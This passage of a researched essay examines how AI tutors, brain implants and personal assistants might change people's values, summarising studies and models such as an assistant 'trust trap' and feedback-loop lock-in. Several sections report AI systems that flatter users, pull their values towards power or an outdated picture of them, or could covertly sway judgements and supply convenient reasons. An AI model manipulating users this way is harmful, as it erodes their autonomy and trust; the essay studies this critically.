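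The essay warns about the political left in particular, but its best argument applies equally to a government of any party or to a company. Teachers have biases, but each decides how far to follow an instruction from above, so it's much easier to make a few AI models comply than hundreds of thousands of teachers. Teng and colleagues' experiment with adults suggests that selective emphasis can work, at least briefly.

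Human schools impose values too. Someone chooses the novels, decides which wars to cover and disciplines the students. The American Mind accepts that today's models may be less ideological than some teachers and school boards. The fact that AI tutors carry values therefore doesn't seem to be enough reason to object to them.

It doesn't answer the worry about concentration. When ten thousand teachers each have their own biases, some of the biases cancel out, and a pupil who dislikes one teacher's view will probably hear another next year. If one model is biased, all its pupils are exposed to the same bias. But a single model is easier to inspect and correct than ten thousand teachers. The American Mind suggests asking every widely used model the same questions each year and publishing the answers, letting families choose among tutors with different outlooks, and giving parents access to their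 children's chats. Annual questions would detect openly stated positions like those Autenrieth measured, but they would be worse at detecting what a tutor habitually leaves out.

### Stein's broken chain

The educator and writer Zak Stein has a more basic objection, which would apply even to a tutor whose values everyone liked. *The Personhood Conferral Problem* (Stein, 2024) starts from the idea that human culture survives because older people spend years attending to things with younger ones and talking about them. Besides facts, children learn this way to answer for what they say, because other people hold them to it. For example, a shopkeeper who hangs up a "closed" sign and goes on selling owes people an explanation, and if shopkeepers do this often enough, the sign stops meaning anything.

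Stein argues that a chatbot can't take on the obligations that its words would create for a person, because it has no standing in a community that it could lose by lying or breaking its word. Children who treat it as a person would therefore do part of their growing up with something outside the system of mutual accountability they are supposed to be joining. A generation that grew up mainly with machines might no longer recognise itself as continuous with earlier ones. Stein wants a minimum age of 18 for using AI that closely imitates a person.

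The harm could also stay hidden for years. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Zak Stein on K-12 Education in the AI Era*, Stein grants that a robot nanny might teach a child three languages and keep the child safer than a human nanny would. The trouble would appear only when the child was nearly grown up and had to make sense of people raised by humans.

Even if chatbots have no obligations, the conclusion is open to doubt, because children have learned for centuries from books, which can't keep promises either. Stein would reply that a book doesn't pose as a person. He isn't against technology in schools, but he distinguishes tools that leave people stronger after they stop using them from tools that work like an exoskeleton, which lifts the weight but builds no muscle.

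Stein's worst case also requires AI to take over much of family life, not only teaching. A girl who does maths with an AI all morning and plays football with her friends all afternoon is not being raised by machines. Stein argues from philosophy, not from measurements of children, so the case for a catastrophe is speculative. But he raises a good, narrower question about whether a child can learn to keep promises from something that loses nothing when the child breaks one.

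### Could a tutor teach good habits of mind?

In *The calculator analogy*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that developers should design AI to encourage epistemic virtues, which are habits of good thinking such as patience, humility and vigilance about what one is told. An AI tutor could ask students for their own attempt before helping, or stop to ask how sure they are of an answer.

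Teachers had similar fears about calculators in the 1970s. Decades of studies then found that pupils' maths held steady or improved slightly, and that they enjoyed the subject more. The gains were largest when teachers built lessons around the calculator. But a student splitting a restaurant bill with a calculator still has to decide what to add and divide, and then make sense of the result. A language model can do all of that, so Voinea and colleagues think its design has to give the student a reason to keep thinking.

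Some evidence suggests that this can work. Voinea and colleagues cite a study in which students who revised AI-written drafts showed stronger critical thinking than students who wrote alone. They also cite a meta-analysis that found AI's effects on autonomy and agency to be smaller and more fragile than its effects on knowledge and skills. Brookings, an American think tank, points to gains in learning, motivation and engagement, and notes that AI tutors can spare pupils from lessons pitched at the middle of the class.

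Good habits of mind would support at least one of Schwartz's values, freedom of thought, but they wouldn't replace what children learn from sharing a teacher or falling out with a friend. If pupils rate tutors higher when they just give the answer, training on those ratings could undo the good design.

### What the trials have measured

Trials of AI tutors have mostly measured learning over short periods. In *StudentBench* (2026), adults preparing for the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones, but the study measured gains only immediately afterwards. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that choosing practice problems to suit each student raised exam results by 0.15 standard deviations. It also notes that only 13 of 44 earlier studies of AI and learning performance lasted more than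 eight weeks.

One longer study, *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026), is designed to follow pupils through high school and beyond, measuring their grades, engagement, persistence and what they go on to do. Persistence comes closest to a value, and the study usefully separates pupils who try again and improve from those who try again without improving. But a pupil may persist because the software makes it easy, without caring more about effort elsewhere.

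In *Pedagogical Interaction and Social Values in Lifelong Learning*, Balceraite, Vindaca and Usca (2026) come nearest to measuring learners' values. They asked 160 Latvian adults, aged 25 to 72, to rate ten of Schwartz's values from 1 to 10, once for the present and once from memory for the time before AI became widespread. None of the ten ratings changed significantly. Security, the highest, went from 8.07 to 8.12. Power rose the most, from 4.75 to 5.04 (p = 0.11).

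Balceraite and colleagues conclude that core values are stable, but their study can't show that, because people whose values have drifted may well remember always feeling as they do now, and the study had no comparison group that had lived without AI. It also provides no evidence about children, whose values are less settled.

### How fast a changed generation would change the average

If AI teaching did change children's values, the effect on society would at first be small, because most adults would have left school before it began. Suppose that each year's school-leavers make up 1.6% of adults, and that AI teaching makes them score 0.4 points differently on some value, on a six-point scale, than they otherwise would have. Rahman and colleagues found a shift of about that size just after a conversation with an AI. The average across all adults would then differ by about 0.006 points after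 the first year. Both the 1.6% and the 0.4 points are assumptions, and nobody has shown that schooling by AI has an effect of this size.

After ten years, 16% of adults would have had the new schooling, so the adult average would have moved by

10 × 0.016 × 0.4 = 0.064 points.

This also assumes that the number of adults stays the same, that every pupil is affected equally, that older people's values don't change in response, and that the difference lasts for life. The last assumption matters a great deal. Inglehart thought that the conditions of people's youth leave a lasting mark, but later studies cast doubt on this. If the difference instead shrank by 5% a year after people left school, the results would be:

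| Years since the change | Adults with the new schooling | Shift in the average if the difference lasts | Shift if it fades by 5% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 16% | 0.064 | 0.051 |
| 25 | 40% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 62.5 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.12 |

If the effect fades, the change in the first decade is nearly the same, but the eventual change is more than two-thirds smaller. A small lasting effect could therefore matter more in the long run than a large one that fades.

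After ten years, the average across all adults would have shifted by 0.064 points, which a survey could easily miss, but the youngest sixth would differ by the full 0.4 if the effect lasted. This calculation leaves out any influence they have on others, though by then some of them would be raising or teaching children.

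## What would merging with AI do to a person's values?

In a merger, a machine would do part of a person's valuing, whereas companions, advisers and teachers influence the person from outside. The implants that people have in late 2026 mostly read signals about movement and speech, and there is no good evidence that they change what anyone cares about. Electrical stimulation of the brain can change mood and behaviour, though researchers dispute how often it changes personality. Closer mergers are hypothetical. Merging in small steps would protect a person's identity better than their values, although some people expect it to be safe.

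### Three degrees of merger

*Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) lists ways of enhancing a mind, from diaries and phones to brain chips and uploading, which would move a mind from a brain to a computer. Mergers with AI could also range from an assistant outside the body that constantly stores information and gives advice, to an implant that exchanges signals with the brain, to devices that replace brain functions.

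Valuing has several parts too. When Maria thinks about the job in another city, she notices some facts, such as her partner going quiet at dinner. She feels something about them, weighs them against her career, and chooses. A machine could take part in each step:

| | Outside assistant | Implant that exchanges signals | Replacement of brain functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Selects which messages and memories she sees | Could sharpen or dull her attention | Determines what comes to mind |
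| Feeling | Affects it only through words, sounds and pictures | Could raise or lower her mood directly | Produces the feeling, if a machine can |
| Weighing | Offers advice she can compare with her own view | Could make a risk feel smaller | Makes the comparison |
| Choosing | Acts when she agrees | Turns brain signals into words or actions, sometimes by guessing | Makes the choice |
| Who could alter it | Maria and the company running it | The maker, her doctors or a hacker | Whoever maintains the device |

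With an assistant, Maria can still close the laptop and think, but the assistant could influence her a great deal through her memory. Turner and Schneider discuss lifelogs, records from wearable cameras that software can edit into a story of someone's life. If an AI chose real scenes to represent Maria's year, and included her promotion but few of her evenings at home, she might conclude that work had mattered most.

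Relying on a device for memory can also help a person. For example, someone with Alzheimer's disease might use one to keep memories they would otherwise lose. Turner and Schneider suggest that if such a device counts as part of the person's own mind, it arguably makes them more autonomous.

An implant that stimulates the brain could bypass a person's reasoning. In *The Ethics of Thinking with Machines*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) imagine a woman called Alice whose implant detects signs of depression and stimulates her brain to lift her mood without notifying her. She becomes happier, but she used to find meaning in intellectual work and now feels shallow and unlike herself. They warn that an AI might also find patterns of stimulation that sway moral or political judgements.

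As an extreme case, Turner and Schneider imagine a product called "Merge", which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. After that, the customer would have no unaltered part of the mind with which to check the rest.

### What implants can do in late 2026

A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer by reading brain signals, and some versions also stimulate the brain. Elon Musk's company Neuralink has tested one in more than 30 people. A robot inserts threads of electrodes into the brain, and software translates the signals for intended movements into computer commands. In November 2026, the company announced that the US regulator had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*,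 the implant is still experimental. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* also lists an active trial on decoding words and an "upcoming" one on restoring vision.

Speech implants have advanced quickly. In September 2026, the Texas company Paradromics announced that its first participant, a woman in her 60s with a motor neuron disease, had used an implant to speak in real time, choosing her own words. She talked to her grandchildren on the phone. The company also found distinct patterns of brain activity for speech she attempted and speech she only imagined, which brings the technology closer to private thought. These results cover only one person, and the company reported them itself.

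In March 2026, China approved a brain implant called NEO for sale after a trial with 32 cases, according to Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026). It helps people with partial paralysis from a neck injury grasp objects. Its electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain (Isaacs-Thomas, *In a First, China Approves Brain Implant for Commercial Use*, 2026). The American company Synchron, whose implant reaches the brain through a blood vessel, was preparing for a pivotal trial in June, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026).

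All of these devices help people act on choices they have already made. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine profile, Vance writes that Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, would have AI "fused right into his brain". That seems overstated, because the system lets him move a cursor, while he still notices, feels and weighs things himself.

Arbaugh's story does suggest a more ordinary way for an implant to change values. He told Vance that in his years of paralysis he felt he used up resources and gave nothing back. Neuralink now quotes him saying the implant helped him find work. Someone who can work again may come to care about different things, much as people do when they start a career.

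### What companies want to build

Merge Labs has raised $252 million from OpenAI and others to build a brain-computer interface for ordinary people as well as patients. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Merge Labs. The company hopes to reach much more of the brain without inserting electrodes, by combining ultrasound with proteins that make neurons' activity easier to detect. Most of this technology is not yet ready for use in a medical device, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Another company, Subsense, is developing a system that people would install by snorting nanoparticles. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has long predicted that humans will merge with machines, has joined Subsense as an adviser (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

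In OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), the company expects such interfaces to benefit from AI that can "interpret intent", adapt to the user and cope with noisy signals. Interpretation of this kind could affect what a person ends up choosing. One standard way to decode a noisy signal is to combine it with an expectation of what the person probably means:

final odds = expected odds × strength of the signal.

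Suppose Maria means "stay". Her brain signals favour "stay" over "go" by 2 to 1, but the AI has learned from her work emails to give "go" odds of 4 to 1. The combined odds are 4 × ½, or 2 to 1, in favour of "go", so the device writes "go". She would catch a mistake this obvious, but she might miss a message to her partner that came out slightly cooler than she intended. If the AI then learned from the messages she had let through, it would give the cooler tone even higher odds next time.

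A better implant would reduce the problem. If her signals favoured "stay" by 20 to 1, the same expectation would leave "stay" ahead by 5 to 1.

### What patients with AI-assisted implants describe

The closest evidence about how merging feels comes from an Australian trial of an implant for people whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. The device read their brain activity and helped predict when a seizure was likely. Lyreskog and colleagues report that the philosopher Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six of the patients. One, "Patient 6", found the device alien at first but later said "it became me" and "with this device I found myself". Patient 6 slept better, felt able to make good decisions, and could bake and take a shower safely.

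*How I became myself after merging with a computer* reports on interviews with one participant over six years, also from a first-in-human trial of an implant for predicting seizures. She said she felt more capable and more continuous with herself while she had the implant. After doctors removed it, she suffered lasting distress, which raises the question of whether patients should have a right to keep such devices. This was probably the same trial, and she may even be Patient 6, so the two accounts shouldn't count as independent evidence.

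These interviews show that someone can come to feel that a device is part of them even if it makes no judgments for them. They provide much less evidence about values. Patient 6 described gaining confidence and freedom, which may simply have made it easier to pursue things that already mattered to the patient. Interviews also can't show how a person's priorities changed if nobody measured those priorities before the operation, and six people are too few to show how common such experiences are. An AI that helped to weigh options or produce feelings could affect people quite differently from one that warned them about seizures.

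### Does deep brain stimulation change personality?

Deep brain stimulation is a better test of what happens when a device acts directly on the brain. Surgeons implant electrodes that deliver electrical pulses, most often to relieve movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. In a well-known early case that Lyreskog and colleagues discuss, "the Dutch patient" became manic and reckless when the stimulation was on, but was disabled and depressed when it was off. His case shows that stimulation can drastically change how someone behaves. It doesn't show a lasting change in values, because mania is an illness and his stopped when the stimulation did.

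Less dramatic changes are harder to interpret. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues followed 29 people with Parkinson's disease for 18 to 24 months after surgery. Their movement and quality of life improved, but their social adjustment did not, and some said they no longer felt like themselves. The surgery may not have been the only cause. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can also affect motivation, and doctors often reduce those drugs after the operation. A marriage may also come under strain when someone who has needed care for years suddenly becomes independent.

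Critics think ethicists have made far too much of such reports. Gilbert and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found a growing number of theoretical papers about changes to personality and identity, but very few first-hand studies to support them. Lyreskog and colleagues also call the evidence for such changes surprisingly weak. The critics seem right that the literature has been too confident, but this doesn't show that changes are rare, because researchers have seldom measured them. Giving Schwartz's questionnaire to patients and to a comparison group without implants, before surgery and again a few years later, would tell us more about values than another interview about identity.

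### Would the person survive?

Replacing parts of the brain raises a more basic problem. If the person who agreed to the merger no longer exists at the end of it, it makes little sense to ask whether their values have changed. Turner and Schneider set out several theories of what makes someone the same person over time, and these give different answers:

| Theory | What makes someone the same person | Could they survive gradual replacement? |
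| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain-based materialism | The same body and brain | No, once too little of the brain is left |
| Soul theory | The same immaterial soul | Only if the soul stays |
| Psychological continuity | Overlapping memories, beliefs and traits | Yes, if the devices preserve these |
| Narrative view | Such links, plus a story that connects the person's life | Possibly, depending on who or what creates the story |
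| No-self view | Nothing, because there is no lasting self | There was no self to survive |

People who favour merger often hold a form of the psychological view. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water is always changing, but the pattern lasts for years. The body also replaces its molecules all the time, so on this view it shouldn't matter if the new parts are silicon.

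Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from a book by Schneider, answers its title question with a story from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has a brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body. Instead he climbs out of the scanner still dying, while the android starts a new life as Jake. If having the same mental pattern were enough to be Jake, both of them would be Jake, but they are two people. Schneider concludes that to remain the same person, someone must also follow a continuous path through space and time, which would mean that nobody survives by uploading.

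That argument doesn't rule out replacing a brain bit by bit inside the skull, where there is only ever one Jake on one continuous path. Turner and Schneider object that the mind may depend on the living brain, in which case the patient would die at some point without anyone noticing. They also reject the idea that a mind is a program, since programs are abstract and minds act in the physical world. A defender of that idea could reply that a program running on a computer acts in the physical world too.

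Turner and Schneider don't claim to settle the dispute. They recommend adding to healthy brain tissue instead of replacing it, and think regulators should make sellers tell customers about the dispute, just as drug companies must disclose medical risks.

They separate survival from consciousness, which may be easier to test. If doctors replaced a small part of the brain involved in conscious experience with a chip, they could ask the patient whether any of that experience had gone. Consciousness matters for values because feeling is part of valuing. If a chip produced the right behaviour without any feeling, Maria could keep visiting a sick friend and saying the right things after she had stopped caring.

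### Why small steps don't protect values

One advantage of merging gradually is that it might preserve most of the direct links between a person's earlier and later selves, such as memories, intentions and character traits. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024), which discusses people who link their brains, calls these direct links psychological connectedness and distinguishes them from psychological continuity, which needs only an overlapping chain of such links. A sudden merger could destroy most of the direct links at once and so amount to the death of the earlier identity.

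But a chain can stay intact while hardly anything from its beginning remains. Suppose each month's step removes 1% of the direct links that still connect Maria to the person she was at the start, and forms new ones in their place. From one month to the next, she keeps 99%. After 20 years, the share of the original links left would be

0.99^240 ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

A person's values can drift even if their memories and sense of self stay intact. Maria's relative scores on the questionnaire were +1.4 for caring about people close to her and +0.4 for achievement. If each monthly update to an implant lowered the first by 0.02 points and raised the second by 0.02, the two would be equal after 25 months. After five years, caring would have fallen to +0.2 and achievement would have risen to +1.6. She would still remember her whole life and recognise her partner, and there would have been no month in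 which she seemed to become someone else.

Whether the steps go in the same direction matters more than their size. If each monthly update moved Maria's score for caring up or down by 0.02 at random, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the typical total after 60 months would be about 0.02 × √60, or 0.15 points. If every step went the same way, the total would be 1.2. A company that tuned its implant to whatever kept customers satisfied might well push in one direction for years without choosing a value to target. Checking that each update is small would not prevent this, so someone would have to compare Maria with how she was at the start.

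The argument shows only that a person can survive without keeping their values. The android in *Mindscan* is the reverse case, since it wakes up with all of Jake's values but isn't Jake. The argument doesn't show that Maria's new values would be worse, or that she couldn't come to endorse them. People's values also drift without implants, and few would want to keep the priorities they had at 15. Whether later approval justifies a change is a separate question.

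### Who would be in control?

Zohny and Savulescu define a mind merger as once-distinct minds, each with its own brain, combining to form a unified mind. They take this definition from the philosopher John Danaher and his co-authors, including Sven Nyholm. Danaher is sympathetic to the idea and wrote *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* with Steve Petersen. But Zohny and Savulescu worry that one mind could dominate the other, so that somebody is "locked out" of decisions made in their name.

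They imagine a woman called Sarah. She and her partner wear headbands that read their brain activity and let them send each other simple messages. Separately, they use electrical stimulation through the scalp to influence each other's low moods. Whenever she begins to question the relationship, he secretly uses the stimulation to make her feel more attached and less willing to take risks. She takes these feelings for her own. A current through the scalp probably couldn't steer anyone so precisely today, but a better device might.

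Zohny and Savulescu limit their discussion to two consenting humans. A merger with AI may not involve a second person with interests of their own, and the danger would come from the system's training or from whoever controls it. A company could also manipulate far more people than a human partner could, by sending the same update to millions.

The person might also explain the influence away. Zohny and Savulescu describe experiments on patients who had undergone surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres. When researchers showed a word only to the right hemisphere, the patient's left hand picked out the matching object. The word had not reached the left hemisphere, which controls speech, yet patients sometimes made up a reason for the choice when asked about it. Lyreskog and colleagues worry that an AI could exploit a similar tendency in healthy people. It could learn which explanations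 a user accepts and supply a reason with each choice.

Merger could make some abuse easier to prove, though. Threats and humiliation at home often leave no record, while an interface could log every stimulation and alert the user to any they hadn't authorised. Zohny and Savulescu suggest the law could require this, but accept that hackers might get around it. A log would also be less useful against slow drift if the user had authorised every update.

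### The case for merging

Merger might improve people's values, for example by widening their sympathy. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains are connected, are a natural example of two brains sharing feelings. Each can report what the other's eyes see, and when something hurts one of them, both react. If an interface let people feel some of a stranger's pain, cruelty might become much harder. But people who feel someone else's pain may mainly want it to stop, and if the link were removable, the quickest way to do that would be to switch the link off. They might also come to care more about those they were linked to and less about everyone else.

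Better self-control is a more modest and probably more realistic aim. Lyreskog and colleagues describe how an implant might detect a craving and weaken it. For someone who has decided to give up drinking, this would bring their behaviour closer to their values. But the benefit depends on who chooses which urges to weaken. Restlessness, for example, can be a nuisance, but it can also prompt someone to leave a bad job.

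The most ambitious argument for merging is that people need to do it to keep pace with AI. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman argues that if humans and AI both want to be the dominant species, they will come into conflict, so it would be better to form one team whose members care about each other. He thinks merging has already begun and could take many forms, including a close friendship with a chatbot. Hyperdimensional's *I love those who do not know how to live* similarly suggests that people may need to fuse with machines to keep their grasp on the world.

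A closer connection might well help people understand and direct AI systems. But joining two minds doesn't ensure that they care about the same things, as Sarah's case illustrates. Also, if the machine thinks much faster than the brain, waiting for the brain's judgement will slow the pair down, and anyone competing with other merged people will be under pressure to leave more decisions to the machine. This could let them keep pace with AI, but their own values might have less and less influence on their choices.

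## How could many small changes alter the values of a whole society?

A change in values too small for one person to notice could still transform a society if it happened to millions of people. Researchers have proposed several ways AI could cause this, but they rely mostly on mathematical models, simulated people and argument. Data from real people cover narrower questions, mainly how people write with AI and what they type into it, and the results are mixed.

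### Three ways a population can change

Everyone's values can shift the same way, people's values can become more alike, or values can stop moving. Suppose four people rate the importance of tradition from 1 to 6:

| What happens | Ratings now | Ratings in 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone shifts the same way | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| People become more alike | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 2.5, 3.5, 4 |
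| Values stop moving | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |

Suppose a survey asks people to rate how important something is to them, and the average answer is 3. If everyone's answer rises by one point, the average becomes 4, but people differ as much as before. If people become more alike, their answers can move closer together while the average stays at 3. If people's values stop changing, repeated surveys would show no change, which is a problem only if these people had good reason to reconsider their values.

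Each of these can happen without the others. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, for example, participants moved in the same direction, but there was no sign that they came to favour the same values. They did become more alike in how strong their priorities were. A remedy for one may not address another. If everyone had an assistant with a different outlook, people would stay different, but each assistant might still keep its user's values from changing.

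### An assistant with an out-of-date picture of its user

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind modelled a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant (*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, 2026). Each assistant estimates its user's values from past behaviour. This estimate is always slightly out of date, and conversations with the assistant pull the user back towards it.

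Take one person, Maria, and one value, tradition. The model describes her situation with three numbers:

- V is how much weight she gives tradition now.
- M is her assistant's picture of V.
- E is the weight that would serve her best in her circumstances.

If Maria's village is turning into a city, for instance, the customs that kept neighbours on good terms may help her less each year, so E moves. At each step, the other two numbers change as follows:

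change in M = λ × (V − M)

change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

Here λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture, α is how strongly it influences her, and w is how quickly she learns from experience. The full model also includes random exploration and the influence of friends.

Now suppose E moves at a steady speed v. After a while, V and M move at the same speed, some distance behind. For M to move at speed v, λ × (V − M) must equal v, so the assistant's picture trails Maria by v/λ. It therefore drags her back by α × v/λ at each step. Her own learning has to make up for this drag and also move her forward by v, so

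w × (gap between E and V) = v + α × v/λ,

which gives

gap = v(1 + α/λ)/w.

Tomašev and colleagues derive the same result, written as v(α + λ)/(λw). With v = 0.01, w = 0.05, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the assistant triples the gap:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far Maria is behind E | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| How many steps late she is | 20 | 60 |
| How well her values serve her (1 is best) | 0.92 | 0.49 |

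The last row shows how well values fit circumstances, using the paper's formula and default setting, exp(−2 × gap²). λ and w are also set to the paper's defaults, but its simulations mostly use a weaker influence (α = 0.1) and slower change (0.002 per step) than the table does. At a steady speed of 0.002, the gap would grow only from 0.04 to 0.08.

### Why Maria would keep using it

In the model, people judge an assistant by how well it matches them, so Maria may not notice that hers is holding her back. Its picture of her values is off by only v/λ, or 0.1. The chance that she uses it is therefore exp(−5 × 0.1²), or about 95%, even though both her values and the assistant's picture of them are far behind her circumstances.

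Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The distance v/λ does not depend on the assistant's influence, α, so a more influential assistant holds Maria back further without seeming to know her less well. Flattery would make the trap harder to escape, because she would underestimate even this small mismatch.

An assistant could do more damage by controlling what Maria learns about the world. In an extension of the model, people see their circumstances partly through the assistant's picture of their values. If half of Maria's view came through the assistant, she would learn more slowly and feel a stronger pull towards the past, and the gap would grow from 0.6 to 1.3.

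### Delay or lock-in?

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people with assistants, each holding values on 60 scales. The more influence the assistants had, the further people fell behind. After a sudden change in circumstances, recovery took much longer if influence was above 0.25 and the assistants updated slowly (λ below 0.1). In one simulation of an extreme change, people recovered quickly when their assistants' influence was 0.1, but when it was 0.5 they stayed far behind and kept using their assistants.

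"Delay" seems a more accurate name for these results than the paper's term, "value lock-in". When Maria's circumstances change steadily, her values eventually change at the same rate but lag behind. The paper also proves that the effect of any single shock fades in the basic model. With the numbers above, Maria would take about 39 steps to close half the gap after a sudden change, compared with 14 without an assistant. The model doesn't specify how long a step is. Few people would care about the delay if a step were a day, but if it were a year, Maria might spend most of her adult life catching up.

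Something closer to lock-in appears when circumstances depend partly on what people value, as when laws follow public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues call the result double stagnation, because people hold institutions back as well as themselves. If circumstances respond to people's average values at rate κ, their speed falls from v to

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)).

With κ = 0.05 and Maria's other numbers unchanged, society would change at half the original speed if there were no assistants and at a quarter of the original speed if there were. People would lag only slightly further behind their circumstances, by 0.15 instead of 0.10, so someone who measured only that gap would miss most of the slowdown.

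### What makes people alike in the model

In the basic model, friends make people more alike, but personal assistants don't. Suppose circumstances favour a value of +1 for one group and −1 for another of equal size. If members influence each other across the groups at the paper's default rate of 0.05, the groups settle at about +0.33 and −0.33, so neither holds the value that suits its circumstances. Once they settle, each assistant's picture of its user becomes accurate and no longer shifts the user's values.

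The result is different if developers train every assistant towards one fixed set of values. Suppose this set lies at 0, midway between the groups, and pulls on people with strength c. If s is the strength of influence between the groups, they settle at plus and minus

w / (w + c + 2s).

With c = 0.1 and no contact, the groups again end up at +0.33 and −0.33. With both influences, they end up at +0.2 and −0.2. If the developers' values were at +0.5 instead and the groups had no contact, they would settle at about +0.67 and 0, so people would become more alike and the average would also shift.

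Well-connected people can also spread a delay to others. In a network where everyone has similar influence, giving 10% of people badly outdated assistants sets the whole population back by about 10%. The setback is much larger if those people are the most influential.

### A remedy that needs to know where people should be

Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening an assistant's influence when its user has fallen behind and restoring it once they have caught up. In a simulation, this alone worked only for a while, because the assistant kept its old picture of the user and pulled them back when its influence returned. Making the assistant update faster as well solved the problem. In Maria's case, updating four times as fast would by itself cut the gap from 0.6 to 0.3. But an assistant that updates too quickly might mistake a bad week for a lasting change in the user's values.

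A more serious difficulty is that the assistant would have to know how far Maria is from E, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that developers could only estimate this distance from indirect signals. Whoever chose the signals would in effect decide which way people's values should move.

This points to the weakest assumption in the model, that some set of values fits the circumstances best and people are better off the closer they get to it. Getting along with one's society can require bad values. If a country is turning against a minority, people who adapt quickly will do well and those who stay tolerant will suffer for it. Under the model, the tolerant people are maladapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say attachment to past values might protect people from some harmful changes, such as the erosion of human rights.

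It is also doubtful that assistants mainly keep people close to their past values. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, three commercial models moved people away from their earlier priorities, towards personal achievement and power. That looks more like the influence of values set by developers than of an outdated picture of the user. An assistant with a long memory of its user might have a different effect, but nobody has tested this on people over months.

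The paper proves that stronger alignment always makes people worse off in its one-person model. Here "alignment strength" means α, how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them, and the model assumes that this pull causes harm and has no benefit. But an assistant that reminded Maria of a promise she was about to forget would also be pulling her towards her past self, and she might be glad of it.

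The values of λ, α and w are not based on human data. The simulated population also never ages or dies, so the model leaves out new generations replacing old ones. It gives a precise account of how a delay could build up, but does not estimate whether one will.

### When people hear their own opinions back

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a different route to lock-in, which they define as a belief becoming irreversibly entrenched. Suppose Maria tells a chatbot that remote work is bad for friendships. Its developer trains the next version partly on such conversations, and the new version tells her that remote work often harms friendships. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident, though some of the evidence is her own earlier opinion.

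Their model has one AI and a group of people, all trying to estimate some unknown quantity. Each person has private evidence and also listens to the AI, which learns only from them. If N counts the people and the AI together, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI, the group locks in to a false belief when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the total weight one piece of evidence has when it returns to the group through the AI. If it is 0.9, each return adds less than the last, and the total is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten times the original weight. If it is 1.1, each return adds more than the last, and early mistakes eventually outweigh any new evidence. With 100 people and one AI, trust only slightly above 0.1 in both directions is enough to cause this growth.

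A chatbot with a hundred million users would not necessarily cause lock-in. Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows. People also check facts, and AI systems can learn from sources other than their users. The proof also concerns beliefs that can be false, whereas there may be no correct amount of weight to give tradition. People could still become overconfident in a value because everyone seems to share it, but the model doesn't establish this.

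Personalised assistants wouldn't necessarily help, because the same loop can form between one person and one AI. Personalisation might replace one large echo chamber with millions of small ones, where people differ from each other but each become more fixed in their views.

### Simulated people are poor evidence about real ones

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised the group's own views. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme.

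This shows that such a loop can make copies of a language model converge when they are told to trust an authority. Real people might be more stubborn, or might notice that the authority was repeating them. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, give further reason for doubt. They built 1,238 agents from the profiles of respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values, and had them hold 3,895 conversations on topics such as the retirement age and the cost of university.

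By a strict standard, 32% to 45% of the agents expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations, depending on which of three language models played them. Only 2% to 6% drifted later. The true drift rate may be higher, because the researchers compared the first two conversations with an agent's whole history, which included those two. Another AI model judged the values, so all these rates are approximate.

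By the end, the simulated society still looked very different from the survey. The share of agents with moderate positions on both of the survey's main dimensions fell from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%, while the share that combined traditional values with a concern for security and survival grew from 10.3% to as much as 39.2%. Most of the agents whose final values didn't match their assigned ones had the wrong values from the start, so someone who compared only assigned and final values might wrongly conclude that conversation had made the society more traditional.

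### What people type into ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues also analysed 837,989 conversations, covering about a year, between real users and a free service that gave access to ChatGPT. They measured how varied the concepts related to morality, politics or religion were in users' messages. If people and AI reinforce each other's ideas, this variety should fall over time, and fall faster after the release of a new version trained on more recent human data.

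Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. However, it turned downwards at all three version changes the researchers could examine. They then followed the most active 1% of users to check that the change did not simply reflect different people joining. All six measures fell after new versions, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

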